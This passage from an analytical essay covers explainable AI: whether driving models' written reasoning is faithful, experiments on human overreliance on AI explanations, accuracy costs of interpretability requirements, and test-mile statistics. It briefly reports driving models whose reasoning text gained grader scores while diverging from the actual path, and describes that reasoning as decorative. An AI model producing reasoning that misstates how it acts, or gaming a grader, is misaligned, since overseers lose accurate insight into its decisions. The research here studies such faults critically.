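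Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train for faithfulness directly. Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then outputs a path. They trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to check five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification fits the description
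- whether the named manoeuvre fits the justification
- whether the path fits the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

During reinforcement learning, Foutter and colleagues rewarded the driving model both for staying close to a human driver's path and for passing Pinocchio's checks. They trained it on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. All five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning like a human expert and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its path. The model's path was only slightly farther from the human driver's, at 4.32 m on average compared with 4.17 m for the model rewarded only for its path.

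They also used an image generator to add dangers such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model recognised the danger and responded in a way that matched its reasoning in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too small a difference to show much. The paths alone are better evidence, because the new model's path was an appropriate response in 31.8% of the scenes and Alpamayo's in 15.4%, although both models would still fail to avoid most of the dangers.

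The measurement of the gain in consistency is also not fully independent, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both provided the labels that trained Pinocchio and graded the final results. Four people checked a sample of 100 texts and mostly agreed with Gemini. Still, the driving model may partly have learned to write what Gemini rates as consistent.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. Ruling this out would require editing the trained model's text and checking whether the path changes to match, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Alpamayo.

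Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires that the images affect the path only through the text. A car built that way would give an investigator the real reason for every manoeuvre. But if the text missed a pedestrian at the kerb, the decoder couldn't detect her either, because it would have no access to the images.

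## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even if a car's written reasoning controlled its path, the text would improve safety only if someone acted better because of it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people make fewer mistakes, mostly with doctors and paid online workers, by showing them a model's answers with and without explanations and counting their errors.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

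People overrely on a model when they follow it even though it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people agree more often, whether the model is right or wrong, will increase overreliance, but it may also raise their average accuracy, because most models are right most of the time.

Suppose a model reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. This made-up table shows how many scans a doctor using the model reads correctly:

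| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (90 scans) | 81 | 87 |
| Model wrong (10 scans) | 7 | 3 |
| All 100 scans | 88 | 90 |

The explanations raise the doctor's accuracy by two points, but the doctor now catches three of the model's ten mistakes instead of seven. If the hospital kept a doctor in the process to catch those mistakes, the explanations have made the doctor worse at that job.

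*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice its participants saw was correct, so it didn't test whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors. Asking people whether an explanation was useful doesn't test this either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with whether they followed the AI's suggestions for treating sepsis.

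### Doctors and a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* that measured both rows. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians first judged two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions. Three of those six used a reasonably accurate model, and three used one the researchers had deliberately biased. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a saliency map on the chest X-ray.

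On their own, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how the models changed that, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm. One likely reason for the small effect is that a map only marks parts of the chest, so it can't show that the model treats old age as a sign of pneumonia.

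Neurosurgeons also gained little from saliency maps. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

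### Faults that nobody suspects

A tester worried about a case like the trucks on dirt tracks wants an explanation to reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. To test whether explanations do this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with known faults. They added a misleading cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to one class of training images and confirmed that the network had learned to rely on it.

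They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible misleading cues and left the other group uninformed. Some participants saw only the network's predictions. Others also saw one of three explanations:

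- saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image
- the training images that had influenced the network most
- concept scores, which measure how much an answer depends on a feature that the tester has named, such as stripes

The table gives the median rating of the faulty network.

| What participants saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
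|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been told about the cues. That seems slightly harsh, because all three lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers report these drops as statistically significant. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and this network should have been rejected. The median fell below 3 only among people who knew about the cues and saw concept scores.

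Part of the difficulty is that a saliency map cannot highlight a hospital tag on an X-ray that has none. To check whether a network relies on a suspected cue, a tester has to choose images that contain the cue and draw the map for the answer it favours. Maps drawn this way did highlight the tags and stripes, but they did poorly with blurred backgrounds. They also tended to highlight the tag for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm.

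*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unsuspected cues after all. But it evaluates them with a computed score instead of a user study, and people may not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

### Explanations or a confidence score

A system can also show the model's confidence, which is much easier to provide than an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, so each could correct the other's mistakes. Each condition had about 100 workers.

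On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the model alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had influenced the model reached 88%. No kind of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score on any of the three tasks. Explanations written by a human expert didn't help either, although participants liked them more.

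When the model's preferred answer was wrong, explaining that answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions but 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes in the book reviews for themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

In the answers that the researchers analysed, 29 participants mentioned using the highlighted words to read faster, and only 17 mentioned using explanations to check the model. Reading faster this way is risky. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who reads only the highlighted praise will make the same mistake as the model.

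### Written reasoning

These earlier experiments mostly used highlighted pixels or words. More recent ones have tested the step-by-step text that language models produce, and the strongest result in its favour comes from radiology.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with no time limit. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

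Spitzer and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was also right. This suggests that few of them were checking the steps, although some may have recognised the right diagnosis without the reasoning.

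Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. Anyone who always copied its answer would gain five percentage points from the extra correct case, and the total advantage over the plain diagnosis was only 7.2 points. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant effect in the cases where all versions of the output were equally right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues reply that excluding the other cases also removes those in which support made the most difference. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

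Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and the participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. The table shows how often the 25 participants in each condition accepted the AI's answer.

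| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both. Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against an answer, which is promising, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

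Showing alternatives can also make people less likely to catch errors. In the radiology experiment, when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed that choice 63% to 80% of the time, much more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis. A list may look complete without giving any reason to doubt the first diagnosis.

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated the actual traces as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for arguments that a different model had written afterwards and that had played no part in producing the answer.

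*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people who agreed with the model and trusted it more were worse at spotting the errors. Readers often missed omitted steps, perhaps because they filled in the gaps themselves. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes separately measuring whether people understand the structure of the reasoning, whether they can find the faulty step, and whether their trust fits the evidence.

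### Sources, and deciding first

Doctors may find it easier to check a medical source than a model's reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them with its answer. In their experiment, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

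The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues also report two measures of appropriate reliance. When a doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

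The second figure combines two groups of cases with very different results. When doctors thought that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the cases were grouped by the doctors' own judgements, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. No doctors saw CORA's answers without sources, so the experiment cannot show how much the sources added. Still, a wrong answer seems especially dangerous when it comes with a convincing citation.

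Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. The two results are compatible if sources help readers who notice that the sources don't support the answer, but mislead readers who think they do.

CORA's users had to commit to an answer before they saw its advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making people think for themselves in this way can reduce overreliance. But according to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) found that measures against overreliance did not make reliance more appropriate. Such measures may lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much more if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis than afterwards, which is an argument for showing advice early.

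*AI Consilium* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. The trial did not show that doctors and AI together were better than the AI alone.

### Days, minutes and seconds

The evidence that explanations help is strongest for developers, partly because they have days to check an explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, had time to test what the Grad-CAM maps suggested about their doctor-and-nurse network. But the evidence for debugging comes largely from worked examples like this one and from tests with known cues, and neither shows how much faster engineers find faults with explanations than without them. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review of 34 explanation systems, which found that the most helpful ones let users interact with and adapt them.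 Few systems offered this, and using it takes time that operators rarely have.

A certifier may have weeks to assess a network. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had a similar job, deciding whether to recommend one. The results support using explanations to check for particular faults that someone already suspects and that are visible in the image, but not treating normal-looking maps as evidence that no other faults exist.

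Explanations should be more useful to an accident investigator than to a certifier searching for unknown faults, although none of these experiments tested this. The investigator starts with an input on which the system failed, so the misleading cue, if there was one, is probably in the recording.

The model's answer often helps an operator who has minutes to decide, such as a doctor. The experiments give much weaker evidence that an explanation helps the doctor notice when the answer is wrong. Air traffic controllers may have a similar amount of time. Mehmeti and colleagues note that controllers need explanations quickly, but they did not test their bar charts on any controllers. A controller could read a bar chart at a glance, but would need longer to check whether it justifies a change of course.

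A safety driver has almost no time to read an explanation. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. In Tempe, the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, long enough to read about five words. An early alarm would be more useful than any explanation. During training, explanations might still help drivers learn where the car tends to fail, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

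These studies also did not test whether explanations help an injured person contest a decision. That person has to recognise a bad reason, often without the knowledge to check it. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study were in a similar position, and they preferred an argument written after the fact to the model's own trace.

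## What a requirement to explain costs in performance

If explanations cost nothing, even weak evidence that they help people catch errors might justify requiring them. Critics of an explainability-first requirement, which would keep a system out of use unless someone can explain its individual decisions, expect the cost to be high and to rise. Their argument has four premises:

1. Machines that drive, fly or pick out targets improve mainly because engineers build larger networks and train all the parts together.
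2. The larger a network is, the harder it is to explain in a way that is both faithful and readable.
3. A binding rule therefore either limits the size of networks or lets developers comply with empty explanations.
4. A system that performs worse kills people whom a better one would have spared.

### Tables of data

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the kind of data. The loss is easiest to measure for tables, such as a bank's records of its applicants. One leading interpretable model for tables is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) from Microsoft Research, which learns how much each feature contributes to a prediction and adds up the contributions. A bank can plot how much any given income adds to an applicant's score. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) claims that the EBM is about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests, two popular opaque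 methods that combine many decision trees.

The results in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of methods for tabular data, are less favourable. It rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system, and counts each comparison of two methods on one dataset as a game. A method rated 400 points above another should win about ten comparisons out of eleven. The last column of the table shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method for each dataset was than that of the method in that row.

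| Method | Can a person read it? | Elo | Shortfall from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | No | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, many decision trees | No | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost, many decision trees | No | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | Yes | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | Yes | 919 | 30.6% |

The Elo formula predicts that XGBoost will beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and that RealMLP will beat it on about 83%. The EBM usually loses by a small margin, and it and RealMLP were each the best method on one dataset. A linear model loses far more accuracy. These figures are for combinations of several tuned versions of each method, which are harder to understand than a single version. A single tuned EBM has an Elo rating of 1236 and a shortfall of 15.0%.

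The opaque methods have improved since then. Many of the newest are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1904 for one such model, which puts it fourth among 109 entries and 94 points behind the leader. The gap to the EBM has probably grown, but subtracting the EBM's 1292 from 1904 doesn't measure it, because ratings from different pools of methods are not comparable.

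It may be possible to make part of a foundation model readable at no cost. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of one with a weighted average of known outcomes:

*prediction = sum over past cases of (weight × outcome)*

The weights add up to 1, and in most versions, past cases that the network places closer to the new case get more weight. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third repaid their loans, the predicted chance of repayment is 0.7. A loan officer can look up all three. On 55 datasets, this model was about as accurate as existing foundation models.

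The loan officer still cannot see why the network placed those three borrowers close to the applicant, because that part of the computation remains opaque. The average may also include too many past cases to read. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of past cases that share the weight. If the weight is spread evenly over 5,000 borrowers, nobody will check the sum, even though it is fully transparent.

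### Is there a general trade-off?

Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, notes that simple yet accurate models exist for many real datasets. Part of her argument is that if the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do almost equally well on a task, is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make three objections to this argument:

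- Rudin has not shown that the set is large for most tasks, or that a large set must contain a simple model.
- Decision trees count as interpretable, but a big enough tree is not.
- A good simple model may exist and still take too long to find. Finding the best decision tree is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

The last objection has less force for small problems, such as the one CORELS solved for Broward County.

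Crook and colleagues have better evidence from the history of the field. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for recognising images and processing language, and networks that learned their own features then did much better. People can recognise a face but cannot describe how they do it in terms of pixels. A simple model might still be able to do the job, but that would be surprising after so many failed attempts.

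They conclude that there is a real trade-off between accuracy and explainability for some tasks, and that it depends on development time. A team with a fixed deadline may have to choose between the two, while a team with more time can often improve both. They add that a comparison should allow both sides the same time. If one team spends two years designing readable features, the other should get two years to reverse-engineer its opaque network.

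This is a sensible standard, but Crook and colleagues are too optimistic about what the second team would achieve. They say Grad-CAM "demonstrated fidelity" by passing the weight-scrambling test, but a map can pass that test without explaining anything.

### Images and roads

The cost is harder to state for image networks, partly because researchers disagree about which of them are interpretable. A prototype network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts it learned in training, such as a particular beak. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that such networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". It also omits the standard robustness tests for two of these networks, citing a lack of prototype networks trained on ImageNet.

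A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features, such as a bird's red wing, and then uses them to identify the bird. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that simple versions built on strong modern networks were more accurate than its own prototype method, but their explanations were not trustworthy. A regulator who accepted the label "interpretable" would have seen no loss of accuracy but would not have received a usable explanation.

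For driving, the best evidence for the first premise comes from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*, which measures path error as the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the model's six predicted paths. A version with 7 billion weights had an 11% lower error than one with 0.5 billion. Training the smaller version on 2 million video clips instead of 100,000 cut its error from 1.016 m to 0.874 m. With 500,000 clips, the error was already down to 0.880 m.

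These results show that size and data help, but not that training all the parts together does, because NVIDIA compared its end-to-end networks with each other rather than with software that works in stages, such as Uber's. A rule that required software to work in stages and log each one might reduce performance much less than one that required a readable network, but we can't work out how much less from the NVIDIA figures.

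Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, give a more general reason to expect opaque models on the road and the battlefield. Designers turn to machine learning when they cannot anticipate every situation or how conditions will change, or when they cannot write down how to do the task. The sky contains few obstacles, but a vehicle on land has to deal with rough ground, vegetation and people. By this reasoning, a requirement to explain would reduce performance least for an aircraft's navigation, more for a car's, and most for a weapon that has to work out who on the ground is a soldier.

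### When written reasoning improves driving

Lanham and colleagues found that larger language models often relied less on their written reasoning, which supports the second premise. Alpamayo seems to be a counterexample, because NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model drives better when trained to write its reasons than when trained to output only a path.

| | Path only | Reasoning and path |
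|---|---|---|
| Path error in hard cases | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulations in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulations with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between events, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

NVIDIA describes these results as a 12% improvement in planning, 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters. The last figure means very little, because over 75 simulations it amounts to about two close encounters instead of three. The drop in departures from the road and the lower path error are more convincing.

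On ordinary clips, written reasoning cut the path error by 1.6% for the model with 0.5 billion weights and by 7% for one with 3 billion. With only two sizes to compare, this is weak evidence that explanations don't become a burden as models grow.

However, text can be useful without being faithful. Writing reasons may teach the network something during training and then have little effect on how it drives. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) removed the text from four models when they chose a path. Alpamayo 1.5, its successor Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA planned slightly better without it, and OneVL planned slightly worse. The models also still planned mostly sensible paths when the study made their writing increasingly random, to the point of nonsense.

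*CORAL* (Shi, 2026), a controlled study at Princeton, found that training a model with written reasoning made it learn faster but did not improve its final score. The study trained the same model with and without written reasoning, under otherwise identical conditions, and then improved both versions with reinforcement learning. On rare and dangerous situations from Waymo's driving data, the version with reasoning scored 7.96 and the version without it 7.97, using a score based on human ratings.

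Shi's result weakens Alpamayo as a counterexample, but it also gives the critics little support. If a model drives equally well with and without written reasoning, requiring the reasoning doesn't make it drive worse, though the requirement may not have any benefit either.

Requiring explanations would reduce performance more if the best models stopped reasoning in words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a model that proposes one second of movement, predicts what the road will then look like as a set of internal numbers, and continues from there. By default, it explores two futures before choosing a path. A rule requiring written reasons would exclude this design or require a second program to translate the numbers into sentences, and someone would have to check whether the translation was faithful.

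### A smaller network or an empty explanation

NVIDIA's training experiments show how a developer could unintentionally produce the empty explanations described in the third premise. Another AI model graded Alpamayo's written reasoning from 0 to 5, and NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo for different combinations of results.

| What NVIDIA rewarded | Grade for the reasoning | Agreement between text and path | Path error | Close encounters |
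|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Good reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its reasoning, the reasoning text scored higher but matched the car's path less often. A regulator who read only the text would have thought the model had become easier to trust. Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning in the driving models they tested "functionally decorative", and a rule that requires only text gives developers no reason to make the reasoning affect the driving.

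But the third premise leaves out the option of requiring a test of the explanation. Once NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between the text and the path, the two matched more often and the path error fell. A regulator would also want someone to edit the text, as Nguyen and colleagues did, to check that it controls the path. If a model failed that test and was kept off the road, the rule would have a real drawback. But the developer would at least know what to fix, and the rule would not have limited the size of the network.

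### Illustration: the review load

A rule could also require people to read the explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a processing time of 99 milliseconds, or about ten decisions a second. The other numbers in this calculation are made up but plausible.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each explanation can read 120 an hour, so reading one for every decision would take 300 reviewers per car.

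This exaggerates the problem, because most decisions repeat the one before. If the car changed its decision 12 times a minute and explained only the changes, it would produce 720 explanations an hour, which six reviewers could read. Six reviewers are still far too many for a private car, though perhaps not for a small trial.

Reviewers could instead read a random sample. If one person read 120 of the 36,000 explanations and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.5% were bad. But that could still mean up to about 900 bad explanations an hour, and the estimate assumes that the reviewer can recognise a bad one. Storing the explanations and reading them only after an accident would take far less work, but it could only help prevent later accidents.

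### Whether lost performance costs lives

Kwik and Van Engers report that supporters of automated weapons often argue that machines will do less unintended harm to civilians if they are faster and make fewer errors than soldiers. They note that people say much the same about driverless cars. The fourth premise applies this reasoning to the choice between two machines, and it is clearly right if everyone knows how often each machine fails.

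Usually nobody knows how much a gain in performance reduces failures. A 12% lower path error does not mean 12% fewer crashes, and in NVIDIA's simulations the distance between events hardly changed when only close encounters that were the car's fault were counted. A measured failure rate can also be wrong, because the tests may have missed a fault that an explanation would have revealed.

### Illustration: the break-even point

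In another made-up example, an opaque model fails 8 times per million trips and an explainable one fails 10 times. If the explanations prevent no failures, choosing the explainable model leads to two extra failures per million trips. To justify choosing it, the explanations must prevent more than two of its ten failures, or over 20%.

Now add a 1% chance that the opaque model has a hidden fault that causes another 500 failures per million trips. Its expected rate becomes:

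*8 + 0.01 × 500 = 13*

The explainable model is now better even if its explanations don't prevent any of its ordinary failures. The two models are equally good when the chance of a hidden fault is 0.4%, since 0.004 × 500 = 2.

This calculation favours explanations, because it assumes that the explainable model has no hidden fault of its own. If both models were equally likely to have one, and the explanations exposed it in time in a share *q* of cases, the explainable model's expected rate would be:

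*10 + (1 − q) × 5*

This is below 13 only if *q* is more than 40%. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with faulty networks gives little reason to expect a *q* that high. Other tests might also find the opaque model's fault, which would further reduce the advantage of explanations.

The two risks also differ in a way that averages don't show. Over ten million trips, the opaque model would probably cause 80 failures, compared with 100 for the explainable one, but there would be a 1% chance that the opaque model caused 5,080. A regulator could reasonably accept 20 extra failures to avoid that chance, or refuse to if they thought early monitoring would catch such a fault.

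### A guideline from the law of war

Kwik and Van Engers don't think better performance is enough to make an opaque weapon lawful, and they argue that using a fully opaque one could violate the law of armed conflict. Like Boothby, they worry about unforeseeable effects and about errors whose cause nobody can find in time.

*Performance or Explainability?* (2023) offers a guideline for balancing performance and explainability in weapons. It argues that the law sets a minimum for each, and that performance should take priority once a weapon meets both. According to the Asser Institute (2024), this argument is based on existing principles such as the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians.

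For example, an army might require a weapon to identify targets correctly at least 95% of the time and require its engineers to be able to trace the cause of any error. Model A is right 99% of the time, but nobody can trace its errors. Model B is right 97% of the time, and its errors are traceable. Model C is right 96% of the time and is so simple that a soldier can follow every step. Under the guideline, the army would reject A and choose B over C, because B is explainable enough and more accurate than C.

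This avoids both extremes, but the outcome depends on where the minimums are set. An army that set a very low minimum for explainability could choose option A. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) lists the difficulty of translating the law into concrete specifications as a separate problem.

People can also foresee what a weapon will do without explaining its individual decisions. Kwik and Van Engers mention the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. That judgment depended on the rockets' accuracy, which firing tests can establish. Tests predict a neural network's behavior less well, because its errors may depend on features of a scene that no test included.

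### When the requirement is cheap and when it is costly

A requirement to explain sacrifices little accuracy when a readable model is nearly as accurate as the best opaque one, as the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is on many tabular datasets. Loan and benefit decisions are good candidates for such a requirement because the data are tabular, nobody has to decide within a second, and applicants have a claim to reasons. Requiring a developer to store a driving model's written reasoning and test whether it affects the car's path also has little effect on performance, especially if the model already writes that reasoning.

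Requiring explanations hurts performance when a person must be able to follow a whole network that recognises pedestrians or soldiers, because nobody has built a readable substitute that is known to work as well. It also hurts performance if people must read every explanation before the machine acts. Either rule would effectively ban the system, which might still be right for a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee.

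Between these extremes, the answer depends on quantities that nobody seems to have measured:

- how many more crashes an explainable driving system would have than an opaque one that took as much time and money to build
- what share of serious failures explanations prevent
- how often systems that pass their tests have a large hidden fault, and how often explanations reveal it
- how explainable a given system is

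The last of these may be the hardest. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. Even for tabular data, where models are easiest to compare, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found little guidance on how interpretable models perform against each other, so it tested 16 of them to help fill the gap. For driving, there are still no real numbers to use in the break-even calculation.

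## What assurance can rest on besides explanations

London would let doctors rely on an opaque model that had passed a good trial, as they rely on drugs nobody fully understands. For a driverless car, the strength of this position depends on what a trial can establish before the car enters service and what other evidence engineers can add.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of killing someone in any one mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without killing anyone is

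*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A car that dangerous would have only a 5% chance of a clean record over that distance, so a clean record gives 95% confidence that the true probability is lower than *p*. The required distance is therefore

*n = 3/p*

About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

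One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring how often they happen takes less driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, reads from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He argues that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will have them too. But seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A car could have fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still be worse at avoiding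 pedestrians.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Retraining produces a different network, so strictly speaking its record starts again at zero miles. The developer needs separate evidence to argue that most of the old behaviour carried over.

New surroundings cause the same difficulty. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) carried out a trial certification of a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles for surveillance aircraft. When they monitored the network afterwards, it was encountering vehicles and conditions missing from its original data. They recommend a new review for each significant update.

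The formula also treats every mile as an independent trial. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows why this matters, using a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A network examines 12 camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety target allows one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

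If the 12 images were independent, the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the target. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which gives about one missed sign in 20,000 operations by the same formula.

But the images show the same sign within a few seconds, and glare that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, so a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses one sign in ten. Pai therefore uses the formula only to set the requirement, and says engineers must verify the system on data that are not independent.

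Cars in a fleet that run the same network share its faults. If the network fails to detect people in dark coats under a certain kind of street light, every car has that fault, and a million miles on streets without that light will not reveal it.

### A fleet with 271 million miles

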